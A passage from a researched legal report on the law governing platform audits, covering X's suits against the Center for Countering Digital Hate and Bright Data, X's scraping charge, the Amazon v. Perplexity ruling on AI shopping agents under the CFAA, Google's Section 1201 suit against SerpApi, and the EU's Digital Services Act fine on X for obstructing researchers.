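At the hearing, X offered to add costs that didn't depend on the report, including about 100 hours of staff time and new defenses against scraping. Breyer refused. The Center had already published the name of the tool, how it had used it and how many posts it had collected, so he saw little left to investigate. The hacking claim failed because X's costs did not come from technical harm to a computer. On the two remaining claims, Breyer found that X had not coherently explained how the Center caused its loss, according to a summary in HackerNoon's *Recoverable Damages in the Case of X(Formerly Twitter)* (2024). The European Climate Foundation won a separate dismissal the same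 day, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024).

The decision protects auditors less than the result suggests. Breyer did not decide whether saving search results counts as scraping under the terms, whether a ban on scraping is valid when it blocks research in the public interest, or whether using someone else's login was unauthorized. His reasoning about foreseeability also depends on the date of the contract, because anyone who opens an account on X today knows who owns it and how advertisers have reacted to critical reports. The First Amendment argument would still apply to these newer users.

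### The appeal

X told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that Breyer had turned a "vanilla breach of contract" claim into a defamation claim that X had never made (MLex, *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case*, 2024). X said the case was about data security. The Center answered that X was suing its critics because it had failed to persuade the public (MediaPost, *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*).

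Four civil liberties groups backed the Center and asked for a broader ruling that using terms of service to shut down public-interest research violates public policy. Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the four groups, adds that X's reading of the hacking law would make it illegal to share a password with a relative.

The court heard the case on September 30, 2026. The judges appeared skeptical of X's case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's contract damages, and another doubted that the two nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* still listed the case as awaiting a decision in early December. If the judges uphold the dismissal on damages alone, they won't need to decide whether a company may forbid this kind of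 research.

### A fixed charge for scraping

X has meanwhile changed its terms of service. Under the terms in effect since November 15, 2024, anyone who breaks them by requesting, viewing or accessing more than a million posts in 24 hours owes X $15,000 per million. These are liquidated damages, meaning compensation the parties agree on in advance. Knight Institute (2024) links the clause to the case X had just lost, because X would no longer have to prove what the scraping cost.

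*Twitter’s New Liquidated Damages Clause* (Telman, 2024) quotes the clause's stated purpose, which is to protect users' data and X's systems. Users must also agree that the charge is reasonable and not a penalty, according to Data Phoenix's *The social media platform X may be looking to license its content*. That wording doesn't settle whether the charge is enforceable, because American courts generally enforce a fixed sum if it is a sensible forecast of a loss that would be hard to prove, and reject it if its real purpose is to punish.

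The charge works out at 1.5 cents per post. At that rate the Center's 9,615 posts would have cost about $144, but it would have owed nothing because that number is far below the million posts that trigger the charge. The persona agents on X recorded fewer than 250,000 decisions in more than three weeks. Most audits of this size would therefore avoid the charge, though they could still face other claims.

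Large volunteer projects face greater risk under the clause, which also covers people who induce or help others to break the terms. The January 2026 wording, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, makes them "jointly and severally liable", so X could demand the whole sum from any one of them. Real users averaged 158 posts a day in the 2024 experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. At that rate, about 6,300 volunteers would together view a million posts in a day. However, a court might not add their reading together, or might decide that recording a post someone has already seen is not a new access.

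Fortune (2024) reports that X also changed where it can sue, moving disputes to a Texas county more than 200 miles from its headquarters. George W. Bush and Donald Trump had appointed the federal judges there. The move could deprive a defendant of the California law that let Breyer strike the contract claim early. Texas has a similar law, but the federal appeals court that covers the state held in 2019 that it doesn't apply in federal court. An automated summary in ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service* lists both the charge and the Texas courts in the version dated October 9, 2026.

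### Does copyright law override the contract?

In May 2024 another California judge, William Alsup, dismissed X's suit against Bright Data, a company that scrapes public posts and sells them. Alsup considered the claims about access to X's systems separately from those about copying and selling posts. The access claims failed because X had not plausibly shown any damage. Techdirt quotes the ruling as saying that Bright Data's tools relied on X's servers "functioning exactly as intended".

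Alsup rejected the claims over copying because they conflicted with federal copyright law. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal law overrides state law that conflicts with its purpose. People who post on X keep the copyright in their posts and give X a non-exclusive license to use them, so X can't sue a stranger for infringing that copyright. Copyright law also allows some copying, including the copying of facts and fair use, which can cover research and criticism. If X could ban all copying by contract and charge for exceptions, it would have more control over its users' posts than copyright gives the users themselves.

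The main objection is that a contract binds only people who accept it, whereas copyright binds everyone. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago relied on this distinction to enforce a license limiting the use of a telephone directory on disc, even though copyright did not protect the listings. The distinction is weaker for a large platform whose terms cover hundreds of millions of people, including nearly everyone with a reason to copy the posts.

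Alsup's decision doesn't bind other judges, and it did not end the case. In November 2024 he let X pursue an amended complaint about strain on its servers, but still barred its claims over the copying itself. The copyright argument can help an auditor defend collecting public posts, but it helps much less when a platform sues over false accounts or overloaded computers. The data company hiQ had earlier persuaded the Ninth Circuit that scraping public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking, but that defense wasn't enough, and a court later stopped the scraping, in part because of LinkedIn's user agreement.

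### Pressure without a judgment

A platform can often stop an audit without going to court. Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory project used a browser extension to record political advertisements on Facebook. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook told them to stop. They continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its research tools, which they were also using to study vaccine misinformation.

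Facebook said that its 2019 privacy settlement with the FTC required it to act. Two days later, an FTC official wrote to the company that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The researchers said that their extension did not collect volunteers' names or their friends' posts. Facebook was partly concerned about information on advertisers, whose names already appear on the advertisements.

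AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, shut down its Instagram project in July 2021 after Facebook made what the group understood as a threat to sue. About 1,500 volunteers had installed the group's extension, which recorded what Instagram showed them, and in 2020 the group reported that pictures of people showing bare skin were more likely to appear in the volunteers' feeds. At a meeting in May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and that the company would have to consider a "more formal engagement" if they could not agree. Facebook denied that it had planned to go to court.

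Defending a lawsuit is expensive even for the side that wins. More than three years passed between X's complaint against the Center and the appeal hearing. X pursued another watchdog, Media Matters, for 15 months in several courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). In 2024 X also sued the World Federation of Advertisers over an alliance that X accused of organizing a boycott. MediaPost reports that the alliance closed soon afterward, before the case was decided.

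The best figures on abandoned research come from a 2023 survey of 167 academics and researchers, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites in its order. Respondents reported canceling, pausing or redirecting more than 100 studies of X, and over half of those interviewed said they feared being sued. The survey is better evidence that this fear was widespread than of how much research it prevented. X had ended free access to its data service earlier that year, which would have made many projects unaffordable anyway, and people whose work had suffered may have been more likely to answer.

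### The visa bans of December 2025

Researchers who are not American citizens also face pressure from the US government. In early December 2025, the State Department told consular officers to look closely at applicants for skilled-worker visas who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety, and to refuse those it considered responsible for censoring Americans. On December 23 it announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions. One was Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive. The others were a former European commissioner, the head of a British group that rates news sites for disinformation, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

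Ahmed is British but lives in the United States as a permanent resident, so he risked being deported as well as being refused entry. He sued, and on December 25 a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from arresting or removing him. The order did not settle whether the policy was lawful. Ahmed's supporters said the government was punishing him for his speech, while the government said it was defending Americans' freedom of speech.

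A visa ban doesn't depend on how anyone collected data. A researcher who follows a platform's terms exactly can still be barred from the United States, and American colleagues may hesitate to plan a long project with someone who might not be able to come.

### The companies' reasons, and the replies

Platforms have good reasons to be wary of people who ask for data in the name of research. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, released a Facebook quiz that collected information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and the scandal contributed to the FTC's $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019.

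Researchers point out that Kogan used an access route that Facebook had built. A ban on scraping would not have stopped him, and most audits need far less personal information than he collected. The posts in the Center's case were already public. X argued that scraping takes away users' control, because they can't delete or change a post that someone has saved. Breyer answered that people who post publicly can't expect to remove a post before anyone reads it. His answer is convincing for ten well-known accounts, but a database of millions of ordinary people's posts is more worrying, since it can preserve what they have deleted and reveal patterns that no single post would.

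Scraping can also slow a website down. LinkedIn has blocked about 95 million automated attempts to scrape it a day. The Center would have added very little to such a load. In total, it collected about as many posts as 61 ordinary users see in a day, at 158 posts each. Auditors can spread their requests over time, but a platform has to plan for everyone who might scrape it, including companies gathering text to train AI models.

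The hardest problem for a platform is telling these groups apart. Its servers receive the same kind of request from a professor, a data broker and a foreign intelligence service. Any of them can claim to be doing research, and Kogan was in fact an academic. Yet X sometimes chooses to make this distinction. Its *Restricted use cases* lets most people share at most 1.5 million post IDs with any one recipient in 30 days, but sets no limit for people doing non-commercial research for an academic institution. A similar exception for scraping would still exclude journalists and independent groups such as the Center.

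Companies prefer researchers to use official data services, where they can check who is asking and limit what each person receives. But these services also let a company decide what outsiders can learn. Delaney and O’Brien (2024), in *ACLU, EFF, and Knight First Amendment Institute*, write that scraping has given journalists and researchers evidence of racist ad targeting and broken promises to advertisers. Platforms have little reason to help anyone find such evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act limits companies' control over access by giving qualifying researchers a right to public data that companies can't remove through their terms of service.

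## Amazon v. Perplexity and whether an AI agent's visit is hacking

An auditor who breaks a website's terms of service risks being sued for breach of contract. If a court treats the same visit as unauthorized access to a computer, the auditor may also have committed a federal crime. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to punish people who break into computers, and the law also lets the computers' owners sue. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on how the CFAA applies to an AI agent that shops on someone's behalf, a question no appeals court had decided.

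### What a company has to prove

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists five things that a company has to show to win a claim like Amazon's:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorization, or went beyond it.
3. The defendant obtained information that way.
4. The information came from a protected computer, which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet.
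5. The company lost at least $5,000 within a year as a result.

A prosecutor can bring a basic charge without proving the $5,000 loss.

Most disputes have been about authorization. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), people had given Power, a rival social network, their Facebook logins, and Power used them to send messages through Facebook, even after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the case established that a company can withdraw a third party's access even if users shared their logins willingly, and that anyone who continues after a cease-and-desist letter is breaking the law.

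The Supreme Court read the CFAA more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a license plate database in return for money, which his department's policy forbade. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy only limited his reasons for using it. It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. It warned that a broader reading would criminalize very ordinary computer use.

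The Ninth Circuit applied this idea to scraping in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). It found that the CFAA probably does not forbid scraping a public website against its owner's wishes, because a public page has no gate to get past (Crocker, 2022, *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn't a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares*). LinkedIn later won on its contract claim, partly because hiQ had used fake profiles, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

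### What *Sandvig v. Barr* decided

Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper set out the five audit designs, was also the first-named plaintiff in a lawsuit against the US government. He and other researchers wanted to test whether housing and job websites discriminated by race or gender. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) describes their plan to create tester profiles and use them to search for homes and apply for jobs, as civil rights groups had long done in person. The websites' terms forbade false profiles, and the researchers feared prosecution.

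In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the CFAA. Otherwise, the judge wrote, the law might turn "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Because the research plan was not a crime, the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research.

This decision does not settle whether researchers may break terms of service, although Morosini and colleagues, who ran the persona agents on X, cite it as allowing them to. The researchers in the case had sued the government over a criminal law, and no website was a party. The judge therefore had no reason to decide whether a website could sue for breach of contract, and X can still do so or close a researcher's accounts. The researchers also hadn't been ordered to stop, whereas such an order was a central fact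 in *Power Ventures*. Because the decision came from a trial court, other judges don't have to follow it.

The decision is still useful to auditors who create false accounts, and *Van Buren* strengthened its reasoning a year later. But the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized, so some criminal risk remains.

### How Perplexity's assistant shopped

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. It worked on Amazon as follows.

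1. A user asked the Assistant to do something, such as find a product.
2. The Assistant took screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers analyzed the screenshots and sent back instructions on where to go next.
4. The Assistant carried out the instructions in the user's browser, which exchanged data with Amazon as it would for any other visit.

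The Assistant could reach password-protected pages because the user had an account. It did not identify itself to Amazon as an AI agent.

Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not allow this. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update to get around it within 24 hours. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity was putting customers' data at risk and that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add products to an existing delivery. Amazon sued in November.

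In March 2026 a district judge followed *Power Ventures*, ruling that the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's, and issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is under way. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained. The Ninth Circuit paused the order eight days later.

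### Why the court held that the user made the visit

Perplexity argued that visiting Amazon in Comet is no different from visiting it in Safari, Apple's browser, and that nobody would say Apple had entered Amazon when someone uses Safari. At the hearing in June, one of the judges, Eric Tung, said, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might instead be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon.

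The panel's ruling of August 4 came closer to the Safari analogy. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so either the user or Perplexity must have accessed Amazon. To access a computer means to enter it. Only the user's computer had communicated with Amazon's servers, so the user, not Perplexity, had entered them. Perplexity's receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entry.

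The judges also relied on the route of the data to distinguish *Power Ventures* rather than overrule it. Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the court in that case had assumed that this was access. The judges found a closer parallel in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a lower court had declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Many data donation projects collect data this way. The Assistant was more active than that extension because it clicked on things, but Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's website either.

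The panel added that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. Under Amazon's interpretation, customers who asked an agent to shop for them might have been guilty of helping to commit a crime.

Groups that defend researchers had asked for this result. The ACLU's brief argued that if a cease-and-desist letter could turn a visit into hacking, a company could use one to stop any investigation it disliked. But the panel decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon at all, so it never ruled on whether Amazon's refusal had taken away Perplexity's authorization.

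### Objections to the ruling

In its request for a rehearing, Amazon pointed out that a user might say only "order paper towels". Perplexity's software, not the user, would then choose Amazon, log in with the stored password and click through the secured pages. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's conclusion that "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions." This is a good argument about who intended the visit, but it doesn't change which computer contacted Amazon, and the judges gave more weight to that.

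Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, agrees with the outcome but thinks the route of the data is a poor test. Many agents now run on their makers' servers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, works on a virtual computer. The same task could then be legal if the agent ran on a laptop but hacking if it ran in a data center, though neither the user nor the website would notice a difference. Wu proposes asking whom the agent was acting for. An agent that did what its user asked would share the user's right to enter the site, and would lose it only if the agent's maker used the visit for the maker's own purposes. No court has adopted this test. Testing the route of the data does have one practical advantage, since an auditor can choose the route in advance.

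### What the ruling left open

The ruling covers only whether Amazon was likely to win, on the evidence so far, under the CFAA and a similar California law. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They said that a company with more control over its agent might count as the one accessing a website. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they did not decide whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The judges also left open other claims, such as contract or tort claims (tort is the law of wrongs outside contracts), and wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

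On September 10, the Ninth Circuit denied Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that was inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly, it will undermine the factual basis for the ruling.

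That weekend Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin observes that both moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law.

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and says that Muse does not. Stores have a reasonable interest in knowing when software is using a customer's password. But identification could defeat the purpose of an audit, because a store that recognized an auditor's agent could show it different prices. Amazon also says that agents bypass the personalization in its shopping pages. If so, an agent may not see what its owner would have seen, and an auditor would have to compare what each sees before relying on the agent's results.

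### Three auditors

No court has yet applied the ruling to an audit, so what follows is inference from its reasoning and from the earlier cases.

Suppose the organizers of the Instacart study had asked volunteers to let an agent collect the prices. A volunteer's position would be strongest if the agent ran on their own computer, used their own account and followed a specific instruction, such as opening a named store and recording the price of eggs. That would avoid the paper towels problem. If the organizers only received screenshots, they would resemble Perplexity.

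But the ruling treats the volunteer as the visitor, so a store would have to bring any hacking claim against the volunteer. The claim would probably fail, because the volunteer has a valid login and a few price checks are unlikely to cost the store $5,000. The volunteer's position would be weaker if the store had closed the account and the volunteer had opened another to continue, or if the agent ran on its maker's servers. The store could still enforce its terms by closing accounts, though Wu notes that nothing in the record suggested Amazon had done this to anyone for using the Assistant.

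The ruling gives very little help to a laboratory that runs a thousand persona agents from its own servers. The laboratory's machines contact the platform, and the personas are not real users who could count as the visitors. The agents are tools, but the people who run them are persons under the law, so the laboratory is the one accessing the platform, and a court would have to decide whether it had authorization.

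*Sandvig* and *Van Buren* help the laboratory, because anyone can open an account and using a false name breaks only the terms of service. Visiting pages that don't require a login is even safer under *hiQ*. The laboratory would hurt its defense most by ignoring a cease-and-desist letter, especially if it then disguised its agents to get past a block. The platform would reach the $5,000 threshold if it spent $5 investigating each of a thousand accounts, although the judge in X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate accepted only costs that came from technical harm to a computer. The court's location also matters, because Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal courts in nine western states, and X's terms send disputes to Texas, which is not one of them.

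**A company that sells an auditing service** resembles Perplexity if its software runs on a customer's computer and acts only when the customer asks. If the company instead collects customers' passwords and logs in from its own servers, it resembles Power and would need the platform's permission as well as the customers'.

The company's business model could also weaken its legal position. If a shopper asks the agent to check one price, and the company uses the visit to gather a hundred others for a database it sells, the company would be acting for itself under Wu's test. A court might reach a similar result by finding that the company controlled the agent, a possibility the Ninth Circuit left open.

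### Section 1201, a newer weapon against scraping

As the CFAA has become less useful against scrapers, some companies have turned to copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids both getting around a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and selling tools designed for that purpose. Congress had in mind the locks that stop people copying films and music. Breaking the lock violates the law even if the person never infringes the copyright in the work.

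The law also lets a plaintiff ask for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving a loss. If a court counted every automated search as a separate act, 10,000 searches would mean damages of at least $2 million.

Google tried this approach in December 2025 against SerpApi, a company that automatically collects Google's search results and supplies them to others. Google protects its results with a system called SearchGuard, which sends a small program to any visitor it doesn't recognize. An ordinary browser runs the program and returns some information about itself without the user noticing. Software that sends huge numbers of searches usually can't do this, so SearchGuard blocks it. Google said that SerpApi had bypassed SearchGuard.

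A federal judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile it. Techdirt quotes two reasons from the decision. The first is that Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, and many search results contain none, though some include pictures that Google licenses from others. The second is that the copyright owner must authorize the lock, and Google had not said that the owners of those pictures had authorized SearchGuard.

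Google could try to fix both problems by suing only over results that contain licensed pictures and getting their owners' approval. Reddit has filed a similar case against SerpApi, Perplexity and others, accusing them of taking its users' posts from Google's results. That case was still under way in late July, and the defendants had asked the court to dismiss it.

The requirement of the owner's authority would also hinder a social media platform that sued an auditor, because users generally own the copyright in their posts. But the platform could add a clause to its terms in which users authorize its defenses against bots.

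Volunteers who use their own browsers face little risk under Section 1201, since they pass checks like SearchGuard's by browsing normally. Auditors whose sock puppets solve puzzles meant to keep bots out face greater risk, as do companies that sell software to solve them. Researchers who test AI models face a related problem with the access controls on those models, and have asked for an exemption.

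## The European fine on X and the right to collect public data

In the United States, auditors mostly have to argue that a company can't punish them for collecting data. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest companies to give data access to people who study risks in the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued the first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million (about $137 million). Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers.

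### Who may have which data

The researchers' right comes from Article 40(12), which applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, a status that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must give qualifying researchers access "without undue delay" to data that anyone can see on their websites or apps, such as public posts and their share counts.

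The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which explains the fine, sets out who qualifies. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, and show that their project needs it. They may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and threats to elections. They don't need a university post or an address in the EU. An American academic, or perhaps a freelance journalist, could therefore qualify with a project on European elections.

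Article 40(4) covers data the public can't see, such as a company's internal tests of its recommendation system. Applicants must belong to a research organization and apply through a national regulator. Applications opened in October 2025, but progress has been slow. In May 2026 the Commission and national regulators met the companies to help launch the first data requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Regulators were still assessing applications then, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*.

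### What X did with applications

Until spring 2023, Twitter had a program that let thousands of academics download up to 10 million posts a month for free. When Article 40(12) began to apply to X that August, researchers had to buy the same service as businesses, which cost $5,000 a month for a million posts and at least $42,000 a month for larger amounts. X said researchers could also have asked for free access by email. But it had published the address only as a general contact for questions, and none of the researchers the Commission interviewed knew they could use it to request access.

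X introduced an application form in November 2023. X received 143 applications by the end of the year and approved none before January 26, 2024. By May 8 it had admitted 12 researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports an acceptance rate of 4.7 percent that month, which would mean about 255 applications. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) gives a rejection rate of 95.8 percent. The two rates add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't be shares of the same total, but both suggest that X admitted about one applicant in twenty.

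The Commission objected first to how X decided who was eligible. X rejected many projects because they were not "solely" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission reads that word as a limit on what researchers use the data for, and they can still study other countries if the comparison helps explain a European risk. One successful applicant had deliberately written a proposal so narrow that X could not refuse it. X still asked three times for confirmation that the project would cover only misinformation about elections.

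X also turned down at least two researchers for being outside the EU, one of them after four months of questions. Its application form asked about board members and indirect funding, which the law does not require applicants to disclose. Two researchers told the Commission they suspected X of trying to find out who was paying for research on platforms. X's lawsuits against its critics made that suspicion more plausible.

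Three employees reviewed applications alongside other work. Most rejections followed a template with no room for specific reasons, and X told applicants in the emails that nobody would read a reply. Researchers with access could download up to a million posts a month, a tenth of Twitter's old limit, and X told them about this limit only after approving them. Access lasted about six months, even for someone whose project ran until September 2026. Marsh and Seiling note that the length of access was the only complaint the Commission did not uphold.

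X answered that the Commission had never issued detailed rules and had closely examined only four rejections, chosen because they looked especially flawed. The second point is fair, since four hand-picked cases can't show how often X was wrong. But much of the case doesn't depend on that rate, because the fees, the delays and the ban on scraping affected qualified researchers whether or not X judged their applications correctly.

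### Why researchers may scrape without asking

X argued that its rule against scraping without written consent was not a ban on research, because researchers could ask for permission and none had. The Commission rejected the argument for several reasons.

1. The law requires access without undue delay. Its preamble adds that companies "should not prevent" qualifying researchers from using public data.
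2. X has to issue a password or key before anyone can use its data service, but a researcher can copy a public page without any help from X. Waiting for permission to do so is therefore an unnecessary delay.
3. If X would approve every qualifying researcher, asking adds nothing. If X might refuse some of them, it is claiming a power to withhold something the law has already given them.

The Commission also argued that the official data service can't replace scraping. Researchers need to record feeds themselves to test how X's algorithm responds to users' behavior and to check whether the official data is complete.

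X objected that scraping strains its servers, encourages fake accounts and costs it data sales. The Commission replied that only qualifying researchers would benefit, and that X could still use technical checks to find and stop everyone else.

X's better argument is that Article 40(12) never mentions scraping, and that a preamble can help interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. The Commission answers that a company does not "give access" to public data if its contract forbids people to collect it. This is a reasonable reading, but the EU's courts have the final word.

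For now, researchers must judge for themselves whether they qualify. Marsh and Seiling explain that a platform may block anyone who scrapes without asking, and that person would then have to prove to the platform that they meet the conditions. Researchers also remain responsible for any personal data they collect. Still, the Commission's position should help researchers whom X would never have sued. Some researchers told the Commission that university ethics boards were reluctant to approve projects that broke a platform's terms.

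Some auditors rely on the article for more than scraping. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) cites it as permission to run sock puppets even when a platform's terms forbid them. The Commission's argument about testing how algorithms respond supports this method, but its order to X covers only contractual bans on collecting data and does not mention fake accounts. A European lab running persona agents would therefore have a stronger defense for recording the agents' feeds than for opening their accounts.

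### The plan X agreed to

The Commission gave X 90 working days to propose remedies. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) calls the first proposals inadequate, but the Commission accepted a revised plan in July 2026. X promised free access for eligible researchers, faster decisions and new terms that do not forbid them to scrape public data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to make the changes, so the deadline is about mid-January 2027. An outside auditor will then check them.

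Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had advised that the plan was "overall inadequate". The Board considered the changes themselves partly adequate and objected mainly to the audit arrangements. The Commission accepted the plan only after clarifying several points. Bekavac and Palmieri worry that the auditor will confirm that X has a form and a fee waiver without testing what data researchers receive. They add that X changed auditors after an earlier audit under the Act criticized the company.

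They also point out that X's promise on scraping is limited. X will say that its contract does not forbid eligible researchers from scraping, but it has not said that it permits scraping or that it will stop blocking them. This might matter little in a European court, because the researchers' right comes from the law and not from X's terms. It matters more in practice, since X could detect and block a researcher's script, and the election they wanted to study could be over before the two sides settle whether the researcher is eligible.

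The new wording could be most useful outside Europe. If X sued an American researcher in Texas for breach of contract, a sentence in X's own terms would be a simpler defense than a European regulation, provided X includes it in the terms that apply to Americans.

It's too early to tell whether the plan has worked. Samuel cites a public tracker of researchers' applications, which showed that X had not granted anyone direct access as of July. The tracker includes only correspondence that people choose to share, and it must be missing some successes, because X had admitted 12 researchers by May 2024.

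### The appeal, and a shorter route through Berlin

X and Musk have asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice objects mainly to the Commission making Musk and two American parent companies liable for the fine together with X's Irish subsidiary. The department says this extends European power too far and ignores the legal separation between a company and its owners.

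If the court agreed with that argument alone, it could release Musk from the fine without changing what Article 40(12) requires, but X's own challenge could have wider effects. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has also asked to take part, so that researchers are represented. A spokesman said the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and was ready to defend the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

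Researchers have also gone to court. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, public data about that month's German election. The litigation continued after the vote, and by March 2026 the researchers had won. The Commission took nearly two years from opening its case to fining X, which is too slow for studying a particular election. A court can, in principle, order access for one project within weeks. Marsh and Seiling say it is still unclear how researchers should challenge an unjustified refusal, and the Berlin case suggests that suing is one option.

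In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also broken Article 40(12), through burdensome procedures and tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. These findings are not a final decision, which in X's case came almost 17 months after the preliminary findings.

### What the official tools leave out

Two researchers at the University of St. Gallen measured how incomplete that data was. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, they ran one sock puppet on Instagram from July to November 2024, before and during the US election, and one on TikTok in early 2025, around the German election. The accounts mostly interacted with political posts. Over more than 200 hours, the researchers recorded about 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended to these accounts. They then searched for the same posts through the tools that Meta and TikTok offer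 to approved researchers, and found about half of the Instagram posts and three-quarters of the TikTok ones.

Much of the loss on Instagram occurred because, for much of the study, Meta gave researchers full access only to posts by accounts with at least 25,000 followers, though its algorithm recommended smaller accounts too. Meta has since lowered the limit twice. The table shows what share of the recorded posts each limit would exclude.

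| Minimum followers | Introduced | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before the study | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

People usually quote the first figure, but it describes a rule that Meta has dropped. It also comes from a single account with political interests, so it isn't an estimate for Instagram users in general.

TikTok had no such limit, and most of its missing posts had probably disappeared from the platform. By early March 2025, 23 percent of the recorded posts were no longer online, including 46 percent of the political posts and 21 percent of the others. Some of the missing posts had been viewed more than a million times. The researchers could not tell whether moderators had removed a post or its author had deleted or hidden it. In either case, someone who relies on the official tool will see less of the material most likely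 to cause trouble.

The posts that remained came with less information than a browser receives. In a 2023 comparison, an earlier team found that TikTok's tool supplied 32 data fields per video, while its website sent 186 to an ordinary user's browser. The St. Gallen researchers checked one Instagram post and found 236 fields in the browser and 100 in Meta's tool. These counts are hard to interpret because many fields are internal codes that matter only to the company. But judging by their names, some of the missing fields record whether the platform had added a fact-check, flagged a post as AI-generated or made it harder to share. An auditor would need those fields to study what the platform did about a harmful post.

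Meta also limits downloads to 500,000 comments a week. One of the recorded posts had about 3.2 million comments, which would take more than six weeks to collect.

X's plan addresses none of this. In it, X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining "appropriate", and the Act does not define "publicly accessible". Bekavac, who worked on the study, and Palmieri argue that the term should cover everything a platform recommends to its users. They want X's auditor to repeat the St. Gallen comparison on X.

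### Privacy

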